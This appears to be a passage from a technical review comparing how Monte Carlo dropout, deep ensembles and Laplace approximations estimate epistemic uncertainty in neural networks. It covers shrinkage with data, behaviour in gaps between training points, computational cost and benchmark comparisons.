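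Fellaji and colleagues increased the training set in steps, from 0.5% of the available examples to all of them, and checked whether the average mutual information from dropout sampling fell at each step. Each training set contained all of the previous one. The average fell in every step on MNIST (handwritten digits), in 92% of steps on SVHN (photographs of house numbers), and in 77% on CIFAR-10 (small photographs of animals and vehicles). Deep ensembles did worse on CIFAR-10, where their average mutual information fell in only 42% of steps.

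An exact posterior could also produce an occasional rise. Fellaji and colleagues prove that its mutual information falls on average over the new examples that the model expects, but a surprising example can still increase it. They nevertheless attribute the rises to poor approximations of the posterior, partly because the rises depended on the training procedure. Combining dropout sampling with label smoothing, which makes each training label slightly less certain, made falls less frequent, so that they occurred in 78% of steps on MNIST, 55% on SVHN and 38% on CIFAR-10.

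Many of the problems occur when data are scarcest, which is when a measure of ignorance should be highest. *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole* (2024) reports that large networks trained on few CIFAR-10 images had unusually low epistemic uncertainty, with both dropout sampling and ensembles. As the training set grew, their uncertainty rose before it fell. The one-weight model behaves similarly. With no data, the penalty holds the weight at zero, so all passes agree, even though the exact posterior is at its widest. The paper gives a related explanation for its networks. With few examples, the variety among the predictions depends mostly on the prior or penalty, which may not favour variety.

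These results suggest that the spread often falls when a network is trained on more varied data. But how fast it falls depends on the size of the weights, the number of redundant units, the training method and the length of training, and has no fixed relation to the amount of data. A halved spread therefore doesn't show that the network's epistemic uncertainty has halved, and a spread threshold that suited one version of a network may not suit the next.

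### The cost for systems that explore

The rate of shrinkage matters most to a system that chooses its own actions and learns from the results, because it must stop experimenting at the right time. For the choice between two slot machines, Osband and colleagues prove that the total loss grows in proportion to the number of plays under fixed-rate dropout, but only with the logarithm of that number under a reasonable posterior. Gal and colleagues acknowledge that agents with a fixed rate can make too little use of what they have learned. They tried Concrete Dropout on a system that learns to balance a pendulum on a moving cart, and both the dropout rates and the spread fell from one attempt to the next. The system matched the reward of an earlier one whose fixed rate of 0.1 had been chosen by a search.

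## Whether the spread grows where data are missing

Suppose a network learns how patients respond to a drug from people aged 20 to 40 and 60 to 80. A 50-year-old falls in the gap between the two groups, and a 95-year-old lies beyond both. A measure of ignorance should be larger for these two patients than for a 30-year-old. With some kinds of unit, the spread from dropout sampling grows almost automatically beyond the data. It is harder to make the spread grow inside a gap, because that requires coordinated changes in several weights.

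### Beyond all the data

Take a network with one hidden layer. Unit i computes a straight-line function of the input, aᵢ(x), and passes on ψ(aᵢ(x)), where ψ is the ReLU function. The output is the sum of these values, each multiplied by a weight wᵢ. At a dropout rate of p, the variance of the passes is

$$\mathrm{Var}[f(x)] = p(1-p)\sum_i w_i^2\,\psi(a_i(x))^2.$$

Far from the training data in any direction, the outputs of the active units grow in proportion to the distance, and so does the standard deviation of the predictions. With tanh units, the standard deviation levels off, as it did in the carbon dioxide experiment.

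The range of the training data affects this formula only through the weights, so a band can also widen where data are present. Seoh (2019), in *Qualitative Analysis of Monte Carlo Dropout*, trained a network with one layer of 100 units on 20 noisy points from the curve y = x³, with inputs between −4 and 4. With ReLU units, the band widened smoothly towards both ends of that range. An exact posterior might also widen a little there, since points near the ends have neighbours on only one side. But the curve is also farthest from zero at the ends, and the spread tends to grow with the size of the prediction.

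A band that widens beyond the range of the data is weak evidence that the spread responds to missing data. A gap within the data is a harder test because the spread has to rise in the gap and fall again where the data resume.

### Why one hidden layer cannot show a gap

Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019), in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, prove that the dropout variance of a network with one hidden ReLU layer is convex in the input. Between any two points, a convex function never exceeds the larger of its values at those points, so if the spread is small at both edges of a gap in the data, it is small all the way across.

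The theorem assumes that the layers are fully connected and that dropout never switches off the inputs. It also holds for units other than ReLUs if the square of their output is convex, which excludes tanh. The proof follows from the variance formula. The square of a ReLU unit's output is convex because it is zero on one side of some point and a rising parabola on the other. A sum of convex functions with positive multipliers is also convex.

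The data, the prior, the weight decay and the training method change only the multipliers and positions of the parabolas, so none of them can create a peak. Adding units or changing the dropout rate can't create one either, even if each unit has its own rate. Gal and colleagues' Concrete Dropout, which learns the rate during training, therefore doesn't help here.

A small example shows what is missing. Suppose the data lie at −1 and 1. The function ψ(x + 1) − 2ψ(x) + ψ(x − 1) combines three ReLU units into a tent that is 1 high at zero and flat at zero height from −1 downwards and from 1 upwards. If a single switch controlled the whole tent, the passes would disagree in the gap and agree at the data. But dropout gives each of the three units its own switch. At a dropout rate of 0.5, the variances are:

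| Input | One switch for the whole tent | A switch for each unit |
|---|---|---|
| −1 (data) | 0 | 0 |
| 0 (gap) | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 (data) | 0 | 2 |
| 2 (beyond) | 0 | 6.5 |

With separate switches, some passes drop the unit that brings the tent back down, so the variance at 1, where there are data, is eight times the variance in the middle of the gap. The general reason, given in *'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Foong, Li and colleagues, 2019), is that a sampled function can vary in the gap and still pass through the data on both sides only if changes in some weights compensate for changes in others.

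Exact Bayesian inference for a straight line also produces a convex variance, so convexity alone doesn't show that dropout sampling is wrong. Foong and colleagues therefore compared dropout sampling with near-exact posteriors for the same kind of network, using two clusters of points in two dimensions and a hidden layer of 50 units. One reference was Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, and the other was the Gaussian process that the network approaches as the number of units goes to infinity. The two references were almost indistinguishable, and both were much less certain between the clusters than at them. Dropout sampling was as confident between the clusters as at them, so its overconfidence there comes from the approximation, not the model.

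### What a second hidden layer makes possible

Foong and colleagues also prove a more encouraging result for networks with two or more hidden layers. At any dropout rate between 0 and 1, such a network can match any continuous average prediction and any continuous variance over a bounded region as closely as one likes.

In this construction, the first hidden layer produces a shape such as the tent, using many copies of each unit to average out the noise from dropout. Two identical units in the second layer pass this shape to the output, one with a weight of 1 and the other with a weight of −1. The pair adds nothing to the output when dropout keeps or removes both units, and adds the shape, upright or upside down, when it removes only one. This leaves the average prediction unchanged but adds variance equal to 2p(1 − p) times the square of the shape's height, so with a tent, the variance peaks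 in the gap.

This result fails if dropout also switches off the inputs. In a network with a single input, a fraction p of the passes then give an output that doesn't depend on the input. If the standard deviation is below ε at two inputs, the average predictions there can differ by at most 2ε√(2/p), however deep the network is. At a dropout rate of 0.5, for example, the standard deviation can't be below 0.1 at two inputs whose average predictions differ by more than 0.4. The restriction weakens quickly as the number of inputs grows. In the curve-fitting experiments in the thesis chapter *Uncertainty Quality*, Gal never dropped the input, because half the sampled functions would otherwise have been flat.

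### Whether training finds the peak

The dropout loss gives little reason to expect the spread to peak where data are missing. Apart from the penalty on large weights, the loss depends only on the dropout passes at the training inputs. At a fixed dropout rate, no term gets smaller when the spread in a gap between training inputs gets larger, so any spread there is a by-product of the weights that fit the data.

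Foong and colleagues tested networks with one to ten hidden layers of 50 units, a dropout rate of 0.05 and the weight decay that the variational derivation prescribes. At 300 points on the line joining the two clusters, they compared the standard deviation from dropout sampling with that of the Gaussian process. Dropout sampling's standard deviation was often about ten times too small between the clusters and somewhat too large at them, and adding layers did not help. A prior that allowed less variation made dropout sampling less overconfident between the clusters but even more uncertain at them. The researchers found a similar lack of extra uncertainty between random clusters in five dimensions, including with three hidden layers.

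Foong and colleagues tested whether the training runs had simply failed to reach a good solution with a lower loss. They first trained a network with two hidden layers to copy the mean and variance of the Gaussian process, including the peak in the gap. They then shifted gradually to the ordinary dropout loss and trained for another 100,000 steps, after which the peak had disappeared. They conclude that the loss is at least part of the cause.

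They also measured the effect on active learning. The data were 11,934 records of ship propulsion plants, each with 14 measurements. The records vary mostly along a single direction, so many lie roughly between others. Each system started with five labelled examples and added 50 more, always taking the one with the highest variance. The table gives the test error, scaled so that always predicting the average gives about 1.

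| Hidden layers | Gaussian process, by variance | Gaussian process, at random | Dropout, by variance | Dropout, at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.38 | 0.43 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.45 | 0.47 |

With one hidden layer, choosing examples by their dropout variance tripled the error compared with choosing at random. It clearly helped only with three layers, where it reduced the error by about a tenth. The dropout variance also stayed high around clusters that already had many labels, so the system kept choosing examples there. This looks more like the variance failing to shrink where there are data than failing to grow where data are missing.

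The usual regression benchmarks can't reveal overconfidence in gaps in the training data, because their test points come at random from the same regions as the training points. Dropout sampling scores well on those benchmarks but could still perform poorly in gaps. Foong, Li and colleagues built a version that tests gaps by sorting each dataset along one input and holding out the middle third. On the energy and ship datasets, a network with no weight uncertainty and one with a separate Gaussian for every weight both failed badly, but the researchers did not test dropout sampling.

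### A direct test on known curves

Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025), in *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*, tested dropout sampling both in a gap between training points and outside their range. They generated data from a sine wave plus a random parabola, with no training points between −0.5 and 0.5. The training sets had 15, 50 or 150 points, with measurement noise of standard deviation 0.05. The dropout network had two hidden layers of 32 ReLU units and a dropout rate of 0.15. They compared this network with a Gaussian process and with a Bayesian neural network whose weights they sampled by a form of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo.

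All three methods fitted the curve better with more data, even inside the gap. The 95% intervals of the Gaussian process and the sampled Bayesian network widened in the gap and beyond the ends of the data. The dropout interval stayed nearly the same width everywhere. When Djupskås and colleagues raised the noise to 0.2, with 50 training points, the dropout interval widened overall but was still no wider in the gap than elsewhere.

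The test that found no extra width beyond the data used inputs only from −1.3 to 1.3, so it covered just a short distance past them. With ReLU units, the growth in spread is clearest far from the data, so this result need not conflict with the carbon dioxide experiment.

Djupskås and colleagues then tested a surface over two inputs, leaving a hole in the training data where the surface rippled rapidly. The dropout network had two layers of 124 units and was trained on 10,000 points, while the Gaussian process was trained on 500. They chose these numbers so that the two methods would fit the training data about equally well. They did not run the sampled Bayesian network. The Gaussian process's uncertainty was higher in the hole. The dropout variance was constant across the surface, although the network's errors in the hole were large.

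The sampled Bayesian network used tanh units and the dropout network used ReLU units, so this comparison isolates the method of inference less cleanly than the one by Foong and colleagues. The Gaussian process is a good reference for where data are missing, but not for how large the errors will be. With its settings fixed, its variance depends only on where the inputs lie, so it would have widened in the hole with or without ripples. Djupskås and colleagues acknowledge that fully rejecting dropout sampling would take further experiments.

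Their most informative result came from changing the random starting weights. Networks with different starts made different average predictions, but each network's dropout interval was nearly constant. The networks disagreed most where data were scarce, so pooling predictions from several starts gave an interval that widened in the gap and beyond the data, much like the intervals from the two Bayesian methods. The match was closer when they trained the networks without dropout. The widening therefore came from differences between separately trained networks, which a single dropout network can't capture.

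### Larger networks and other dropout rates

A defender of dropout sampling can object that these networks were small. In *Deep Insights*, Gal advises using networks with more parameters than the task needs, because they can fit the data in more ways and so give larger uncertainty far from it. Gal adds that larger networks need higher dropout rates, and that an architecture chosen for accuracy may not suit estimating uncertainty. These networks had layers of 32 or 50 units with dropout rates of 0.15 or 0.05, which is very different from what Gal advises.

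Gal's solar irradiance test partly supports the objection, because the band widened in the gaps, though not by enough. The network in *Uncertainty Quality* had five hidden layers of 1,024 ReLU units. So the constant band that Djupskås and colleagues found may be specific to small networks, but the overconfidence in gaps seems more general. With a single hidden layer, the convexity theorem rules out a peak however wide that layer is.

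In *Liberty or Depth*, Farquhar, Smith and Gal (2020) argue that the posteriors of bigger networks may be close to approximations that give every weight its own independent distribution, so that modelling the correlations between weights becomes unnecessary. They warn that if they are wrong, people who rely on uncertainty estimates from such approximations could cause accidents through overconfidence. Foong and colleagues reply that this work judged approximations by accuracy on large classification tasks and by distances between distributions of weights, whereas their own work compared predictions with those of a reference posterior.

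Tuning the dropout rate is a less promising way to get the right shape. In the formula for one hidden layer, raising the rate from 0.05 to 0.5 multiplies the standard deviation by about 4.4 at every input, both in the gap and at the data, if the average prediction and its division among the units stay the same. In practice the weights change too, which doesn't always help. Seoh found that the band widened as the rate rose to 0.5 but narrowed again at 0.9, when the network had learned so little that its prediction was almost a flat line.

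Verdoja and Kyrki checked a version of Osband's formula on a linear network of 500 units. Increasing the standard deviation of the training data from 1 to 10 raised the variance across dropout passes by at most about a third, an increase they attribute to sampling noise. Increasing the dropout rate from 0.2 to 0.5 more than tripled the variance.

Verdoja and Kyrki saw similar effects in a network with several non-linear layers, trained on 32,000 examples. When the target was a constant plus noise, the spread vanished if the last layer had an adjustable constant. Without that constant, the spread was the same everywhere, and the dropout rate determined its size. On curves without noise, the spread followed the height of the curve. Such a network could therefore be most confident in the middle of a gap in the data just because its prediction there is close to zero. They suggest applying dropout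 only in the inner layers if the outputs vary widely, since later non-linear layers can weaken the link between the spread and the size of the output.

### From curves to images and text

These results apply most directly to problems with few input variables, such as maps of measurements over space and time, where new points often lie between old ones. Image networks have many layers, so the convexity theorem doesn't rule out a peak in the spread. It is also less useful to describe a new image as lying "between" old ones.

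Foong and colleagues point out that the region enclosed by the training points may have little volume when there are many inputs. Suppose there are 1,000 training images of 10,000 pixels each, and the pixels vary independently. A new image can lie inside the region only if every pixel falls within the range of values that pixel takes in the training images. The chance of this is about two in a billion. Real pixels are strongly correlated, so the true chance is higher, but a new image will often lie outside the region even if it shows something familiar.

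A version of the problem can still arise inside the network. According to *Uncertainty Quality*, image networks usually apply dropout just before the last fully connected layer. If that is the only place, the variance of a raw class score is

$$p(1-p)\sum_i w_i^2 h_i^2,$$

where hᵢ is the output of unit i in the layer with dropout. This is convex in the values hᵢ, which are the features that the network has extracted from the image. An image whose features lie halfway between those of two familiar images can't have a larger variance than both of them. An unfamiliar image that activates these units only weakly gets a small variance, whatever the network has learned about such images. Mutual information also depends on the average class scores, so it may behave differently.

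The spread can nevertheless rise on unfamiliar images, as it did when Kendall and Gal moved their depth network from outdoor to indoor photographs. Researchers still use it for such images. *Galaxy Morphology Classification* (2026), for example, treats the variance across passes as a galaxy classifier's epistemic uncertainty, and considers this estimate more important when an image lies outside the training distribution. It justifies this use on the grounds that the passes approximate a posterior. The experiments on curves weaken that justification, because dropout sampling did not widen in the gaps as a near-exact posterior did. The case for using the spread on unfamiliar images therefore has to rest on tests with images from other sources.

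Language models resemble these experiments even less. They turn words into lists of numbers, and training determines which texts end up close together. Two questions can use similar words but require different knowledge, so there is no obvious equivalent of a missing stretch on a curve. Researchers would have to leave out of training a subject that the network could otherwise have learned, then compare the spread on that subject with the spread on the subjects it was taught.

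## How deep ensembles and Laplace approximations estimate the same thing

Deep ensembles and Laplace approximations, like dropout sampling, are meant to estimate epistemic uncertainty. A deep ensemble estimates it from how much networks trained from different random starts disagree. When Djupskås and colleagues compared such networks, the networks disagreed most where data were scarce, although each network's dropout interval had nearly constant width. A Laplace approximation keeps a single trained network and calculates how far its weights could move before it fits the data worse.

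### Training several networks

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues gave the standard recipe for a deep ensemble:

1. Take several networks of the same design, five by default, and give each one different random starting weights.
2. Train each network separately on the whole dataset, with the examples in a different random order.
3. Average the predictions.
4. Measure how far apart the predictions lie. This is the spread.

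In regression, each network also outputs a variance, which it learns from the scatter of the data. The average of these variances is the aleatoric part of the uncertainty, and the variance of the predictions across the networks is the epistemic part. Many older ensembles used bagging, which trains each network on a sample drawn with replacement from the dataset, but Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that it made their networks worse. A sample of the same size as the dataset contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, so each network has less to learn from.

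A model with two weights shows why the networks can disagree where data are missing, even though no step in the recipe makes them do so. Let the output be w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and suppose x₂ is zero in every training example. Training moves w₁ to the value that fits the data, whatever its starting value. It never changes w₂, because w₂ has no effect on the training error. The trained networks therefore agree on any input with x₂ = 0, but at x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1 their outputs differ by as much as their starting values of w₂.

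He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel*, describe how the same thing happens in extremely wide networks trained on squared error. If f₀ is the random function that a network computes before training, its prediction after training is

$$f(x)=\mu(x)+\Big[f_0(x)-\sum_n a_n(x)\,f_0(x_n)\Big].$$

The first term, μ(x), depends on the training data and is the same for every member of the ensemble. The bracket is what remains of the random start after training. The coefficients aₙ(x) measure how strongly a correction at training input xₙ carries over to x. At a training input xₙ, aₙ is 1 and the other coefficients are 0, so the bracket is 0 and all members agree. Far from the training inputs, the corrections carry over less, and more of the random start remains.

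### Different solutions or variations on one

Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, investigated why ensembles did better than approximate Bayesian methods in practice. They suggested that different random starts lead to different solutions with similarly low loss, whereas dropout sampling and Gaussian approximations only produce variations on one solution.

Fort and colleagues tested this on image classifiers by comparing the networks' weights and predictions. Networks trained from different starting weights ended up with almost unrelated weights and disagreed about many labels. The thinned networks that dropout produced from one trained network made predictions similar to that network's own. Less accurate networks disagree more often because they make more mistakes, so Fort and colleagues also compared disagreement at a given accuracy. Separately trained networks still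 disagreed more than samples taken around one solution, and the gap was larger on harder datasets.

The difference was also clear on unfamiliar images. Fort and colleagues showed photographs of house numbers to networks trained to recognise animals and vehicles. A measure of disagreement closely related to mutual information was 0.384 for separately trained networks, 0.087 for samples from a Gaussian with some correlations between weights, and 0.034 for samples from a Gaussian without them. The researchers did not report this measure for dropout. Their dropout samples also used a range of randomly chosen rates instead of the usual fixed rate.

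Fort and colleagues confirmed earlier findings that a winding path of low loss can connect two of these solutions, although the predictions change along the way. The formula from He and colleagues doesn't require separate low-loss regions, since the ensemble members differ only in what remains of their starting functions after training. Either way, a single dropout network has only one starting point, so its passes cannot show how much the predictions depend on it.

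### A Gaussian from the curvature

A Laplace approximation starts from one trained network. *Laplace Redux* (Daxberger, Kristiadi and colleagues, 2021) sets out the method for modern networks. Training minimises a loss L(w) of the weights w, which is the sum of the errors on all the examples plus a penalty on large weights. If each error is a negative log-likelihood and the penalty comes from a Gaussian prior, the posterior over the weights is proportional to exp(−L(w)).

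Close to the trained weights ŵ, one can replace the loss with a parabola in many dimensions:

$$L(w)\approx L(\hat w)+\tfrac12 (w-\hat w)^\top H\,(w-\hat w), \qquad H=\sum_{n=1}^{N}\nabla^2 \ell_n(\hat w)+\frac{1}{s^2}I.$$

Here ℓₙ is the loss on example n, ∇²ℓₙ is its curvature (how sharply it bends upwards in each direction), and s² is the variance of the prior. The expansion has no slope term because the slope is zero at the minimum. The exponential of minus a parabola is a Gaussian, so the approximate posterior is a Gaussian centred on ŵ with covariance H⁻¹, where H is the data's curvature plus the prior precision, 1/s². This Gaussian is narrow in directions where moving the weights quickly makes the fit worse, and as wide as the prior in directions the data do not constrain.

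The Gaussian gets narrower with more data because the curvature is a sum over examples. If each example adds about the same curvature, a hundred times as much data makes the sum a hundred times larger while the prior precision stays the same, so the standard deviation falls by a factor of about ten. Adding exact copies of the data also narrows the Gaussian, whereas it does not narrow the dropout distribution in Osband and colleagues' lemma. Rosso and colleagues replaced the network with its linear approximation around the trained weights and confirmed that the variance falls at a rate approaching 1/N, where N is the number of examples.

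In classification, an example adds less curvature when the network is more certain of its prediction. With two classes, the curvature with respect to the network's raw score is q(1 − q), where q is the predicted probability. A thousand examples that the network predicts with probability 0.999 therefore add about as much curvature as four that it predicts with probability 0.5. A network that is almost certain of every training label may keep a wide Gaussian even after training on a lot of data.

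Predicting by drawing weights from the Gaussian and running the network with each draw often works badly. *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026) describes the problem as severe underfitting, because the sampled networks no longer fit the data well. The usual remedy is to use the straight-line approximation for predictions too, which avoids sampling. The variance of a prediction is then J(x)ᵀH⁻¹J(x), where J(x) lists how much the output at x changes when each weight moves slightly.

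### Cheaper versions for large networks

The full matrix H is far too large for most networks. A single layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its part of H has a trillion entries. The exact curvature can also be negative in some directions, and then it does not define a Gaussian. *Walking on the Fiber* (2025) reports that this is common in networks with more weights than they need. Daxberger and colleagues use a standard substitute, the generalized Gauss–Newton matrix, which never has negative curvature.

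The Kronecker-factored version saves space by treating each layer separately and describing its curvature as a product of two small matrices, one for the layer's inputs and one for its outputs. The layer above then needs two million numbers instead of a trillion. This version ignores all correlations between weights in different layers, and within a layer it can represent only correlations that fit this product form. A diagonal version ignores every correlation, which matters most in gaps between data, where a larger spread depends on such correlations. Daxberger and colleagues advise against the diagonal version because it did much worse.

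The last-layer version treats only the final layer's weights as uncertain. With 512 features and 10 classes, there are 5,120 weights, few enough to keep a full covariance matrix. The output is linear in these weights, so the linear approximation becomes exact. But Gillis and Trappenberg point out that this version ignores uncertainty about the features themselves. If the earlier layers never learned to detect something, the last layer's uncertainty estimate can't reflect that gap.

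With last-layer Laplace, the variance of a raw class score is hᵀΣh, where h is the feature vector and Σ is the covariance of that score's weights. As with dropout applied just before the last layer, this variance is convex in the features, so it can't peak between the features of two familiar images.

### One weight again

The one-weight model had N measurements of a single quantity, a noise variance of 1 and a standard normal prior. Dropout's spread grew with N there, when it should have shrunk. For a Laplace approximation, each measurement adds a curvature of 1 and the prior adds another 1, so the standard deviation is

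$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{N+1}}.$$

This is exactly the posterior's standard deviation. The loss in this model is already a parabola, so the approximation discards nothing.

A plain ensemble fails completely because every member reaches the same weight from any starting point. The loss has a single minimum at Nȳ/(N + 1), where N is the number of measurements and ȳ is their average. The spread is therefore zero after any number of measurements, and even before the first one if the penalty on the weight is in place.

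Lakshminarayanan and colleagues could fairly object that they designed their recipe for networks with many solutions. They recommend bagging for models whose training always ends at the same point. In the one-weight model, bagging gives roughly the right spread when there are many measurements, but with only one, every resample is identical and the spread is again zero. Osband and colleagues raise the same problem for systems that learn by acting. If a system has never received a reward, every resample of its experience contains only zeros, so all members may predict zero everywhere, leaving no disagreement to prompt exploration.

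They repair this by adding two kinds of randomness. For each member of the ensemble, they add fresh noise to the training targets, then draw a random network, called a randomized prior function, and freeze it. They train a second network so that the sum of the two fits the noisy targets. Where there are data, the trained network can correct for the frozen one. Away from the data, the correction may not carry over, so the members can differ.

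Their Lemma 3 proves that this procedure gives exact samples from the posterior if the model is linear in its weights and both the noise and the prior are Gaussian. The one-weight model shows why. Draw w̃ from the prior and add independent noise of variance 1 to each measurement yₙ to get ỹₙ. The trained part is the difference between the total weight w and w̃, so the penalty applies to that difference, and training minimises

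$$\sum_{n=1}^{N}(\tilde y_n-w)^2+(w-\tilde w)^2, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad w=\frac{\sum_n \tilde y_n+\tilde w}{N+1}.$$

The result is a sum of Gaussian draws, so it is Gaussian too. Its mean is Nȳ/(N + 1), the same as the posterior's. The numerator contains N + 1 independent draws of variance 1, so the variance of w is (N + 1)/(N + 1)² = 1/(N + 1), which also matches the posterior's.

| Measurements | Variance from the prior draw | Variance from the noisy targets | Total |
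|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.008 | 0.083 | 0.091 |
| 100 | 0.0001 | 0.0098 | 0.0099 |

Before any data arrive, all of the spread comes from the prior draw, and later nearly all of it comes from the noisy targets. An ensemble with only one of these sources would have too little spread at one end of the table. The match also depends on using the right amount of noise and the right prior.

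The lemma doesn't cover ordinary networks, which aren't linear in their weights, and Osband and colleagues present it as a sanity check. They also tested the method on a harder version of a common control problem, swinging up a pole and balancing it on a moving cart. Only the ensemble with prior functions earned a positive reward. Bobby He and colleagues extended the exact result to infinitely wide networks. They found that a plain ensemble of such networks isn't a set of posterior samples because its random starts vary too little, so they added a random function that supplies exactly the missing variance.

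### What each method costs

| Method | Extra work before use | Work per prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Dropout sampling | None, if training used dropout | Often 30 to 50 passes |
| Deep ensemble | Usually four more training runs | Usually five passes |
| Last-layer Laplace | One curvature computation and a choice of prior precision | One pass and a small matrix calculation |

Dropout sampling takes less time to train than a deep ensemble but can take longer to make predictions. Suppose a training run goes through 50,000 images 200 times, and training on an image once takes as long as three forward passes. An ensemble of five networks needs four extra training runs, which take as long as 120 million forward passes. If dropout sampling uses 50 passes per prediction and the ensemble uses five, the ensemble takes less total time after about 2.7 million predictions. That number would be higher if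 dropout applied only near the end of the network, because each new pass could then reuse the earlier layers' results.

A five-member ensemble gives only a rough estimate of how much predictions vary. If the predictions follow a bell curve, the estimated standard deviation has a standard error of about 35% with five members, compared with 10% for 50 dropout passes.

Daxberger and colleagues found that last-layer Laplace added almost nothing to the running time of a single network, while ensembles multiplied it. Last-layer Laplace also works on a network that somebody else trained without dropout. However, computing the curvature requires training examples, which the network's publisher may not release. Daxberger and colleagues' formula also assumes that training has reached the minimum of the loss, including the penalty that matches the prior. *Scalable AI Uncertainty Quantification via Generalized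 Laplace Active Subspaces* (2026) notes that people commonly use pretrained weights in place of that minimum.

### Failures of the rivals

The zero spread in the one-weight model can also occur in larger models. Young proves that an ensemble's disagreement vanishes whenever training leads every member to the same best predictor, even if much remains unknown. The demonstration uses a noisy version of the hidden coin, in which the label for type B matches the coin 90% of the time. The true chance of a given label is therefore 0.9 or 0.1, depending on the coin, but the best prediction without knowing the coin is 0.5. The correct mutual information is 0.368 nats. As eight networks learned to predict 0.5, their mutual information fell from 0.231 to 0.00035 nats.

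This result applies most directly to networks that train on many tasks and learn to predict from the examples they receive. An ordinary deep ensemble, trained once on one dataset, is closer to the model with two weights. For linear models of that kind, Young shows that the ensemble's variance is proportional to the square of the scale of the starting weights, so doubling that scale quadruples the variance even when the data stay the same. This is a serious problem when the size of the variance matters. It is less serious for ranking inputs, because in Young's formula the ensemble's variance differs from the exact posterior variance by the same constant factor for every input.

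An ensemble's variance can even have the wrong pattern across inputs. Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2024), in *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, studied networks with a random, fixed hidden layer and more hidden units than training examples. They proved that the variance of an ensemble of such networks measures how much the predictions would change if the hidden layer became infinitely wide. This variance is proportional to a Gaussian process's posterior variance if the hidden units' outputs follow Gaussian distributions, but not in general. With ReLU units, the ensemble variance and the posterior variance differed substantially.

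In the Gaussian case, the ensemble's variance also depends on the size of the network and the scale of the target, a weakness that critics find in dropout sampling too. With 100 training examples, increasing the number of hidden units from 201 to 1,101 makes the variance ten times smaller, and doubling every label makes it four times larger.

Larger networks may make this worse. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (2024) shows that if each ensemble member is itself an average of many models, the disagreement between members shrinks towards zero as each average includes more models. A large network may behave partly like such an average, which could help explain why Fellaji and colleagues mostly found less mutual information in ensembles of larger networks.

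Laplace approximations also describe only the surroundings of one solution, so they miss the differences between solutions that Fort and colleagues found. The Gaussian depends on which of many equivalent sets of weights represents the network. Multiplying all the weights into a ReLU unit by 10 and dividing those out of it by 10 leaves every prediction unchanged, but it changes the curvature and therefore the estimated uncertainty. In practice, the spread doesn't always shrink as data is added. Rosso and colleagues applied a Laplace approximation to a small set of weights added to the language model Phi-2 for further training. The uncertainty stayed flat however much of the new data they used, which they attribute to the vast amount of text the model had already been trained on.

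A method can therefore outperform dropout sampling without measuring what a network does not know. A plain ensemble could outperform dropout in every comparison on images and still give zero uncertainty for a quantity measured once, with noise.

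## What direct comparisons have found

Most datasets give each image a single label, which isn't enough to tell how far a network's probabilities are from the right ones. Paplhám and colleagues therefore used CIFAR-10H, which adds about fifty human labels to each of the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10. If 45 out of 50 people call a blurry picture a cat, the researchers take the right prediction to be 90% cat and calculate the network's regret from that. They compared fourteen ways of estimating uncertainty, including dropout sampling, a deep ensemble and a last-layer Laplace approximation. All fourteen used ResNet-18, a standard image network, trained on 45,000 images with one label each.

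Fifty labels give only an estimate of the right probability. If the true chance of "cat" is 0.9, the share of people who say "cat" has a standard error of about 0.04. The labels also record what people can make out in a tiny photograph, which may differ from what is actually in it. Fifty labels are still a much more reliable reference than one.

### How well the spread ranks regret

To score a method, Paplhám and colleagues sorted the test images by the method's uncertainty estimate, lowest first. They calculated the average regret on the first image, the first two, the first three and so on, then averaged these values. They rescaled the result so that sorting by the true regret gives 0 and sorting at random gives 1.

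For example, the dropout network with a rate of 0.1 had an average regret of 0.336 nats per image, and a random order leaves that average unchanged at every coverage. Sorting by mutual information lowered it to 0.197, and a perfect order would have lowered it to about 0.03. The score is therefore 0.540, which means that sorting by mutual information achieved a little under half of the possible reduction.

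| Method | Ranking by epistemic score | Ranking by aleatoric score | Average regret after epistemic ranking (nats) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout, p = 0.1 | 0.540 | 0.501 | 0.197 | 94.9% |
| Dropout, p = 0.5 | 0.557 | 0.517 | 0.228 | 93.4% |
| Deep ensemble, five networks | 0.478 | 0.450 | 0.136 | 95.9% |
| Last-layer Laplace | 0.476 | 0.466 | 0.191 | 94.8% |
| SWAG | 0.246 | 0.217 | 0.112 | 90.0% |
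| Evidential network | 0.153 | 0.152 | 0.814 | 90.3% |

SWAG continues training an already trained network, saves its weights after each epoch, and samples from a Gaussian fitted to the saved weights. An evidential network needs only one forward pass per prediction, because it outputs the parameters of a distribution over the class probabilities.

Each figure is an average over three training runs. The standard deviation between runs was at most 0.016 for the two dropout versions and 0.012 for the ensemble, so the ensemble's lead of about 0.06 over dropout is probably not due to chance. The standard deviation for Laplace was 0.033, so the difference of 0.002 between Laplace and the ensemble is too small to be meaningful.

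The ranking score doesn't measure how large a network's mistakes are. The evidential network sorted its own mistakes best, but they were so large that its average regret after sorting was still six times the ensemble's. The score also depends on the loss. Under the Brier loss, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities, the evidential network fell from first place to thirteenth, while the ensemble (0.163) and Laplace (0.186) stayed ahead of both dropout versions (0.214 and 0.225).

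The two dropout rows also describe different procedures. For p = 0.1, Paplhám and colleagues took a network trained without dropout and switched off units just before its final layer. Gal and Ghahramani's derivation doesn't apply to this version, because its weights were never trained to minimise the dropout loss. It nevertheless ranked regret slightly better than the version with p = 0.5. This suggests that meeting the derivation's conditions matters little for the ranking, but it's uncertain because the two versions differed in both dropout rate and training.

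### Why the aleatoric score did better

Mutual information, which measures the spread, ranked regret less well than two other scores did at both dropout rates, with the ensemble and with Laplace. One was the expected entropy of the passes, which is supposed to measure noise in the labels. The other was the entropy of the averaged prediction, which doesn't measure disagreement at all.

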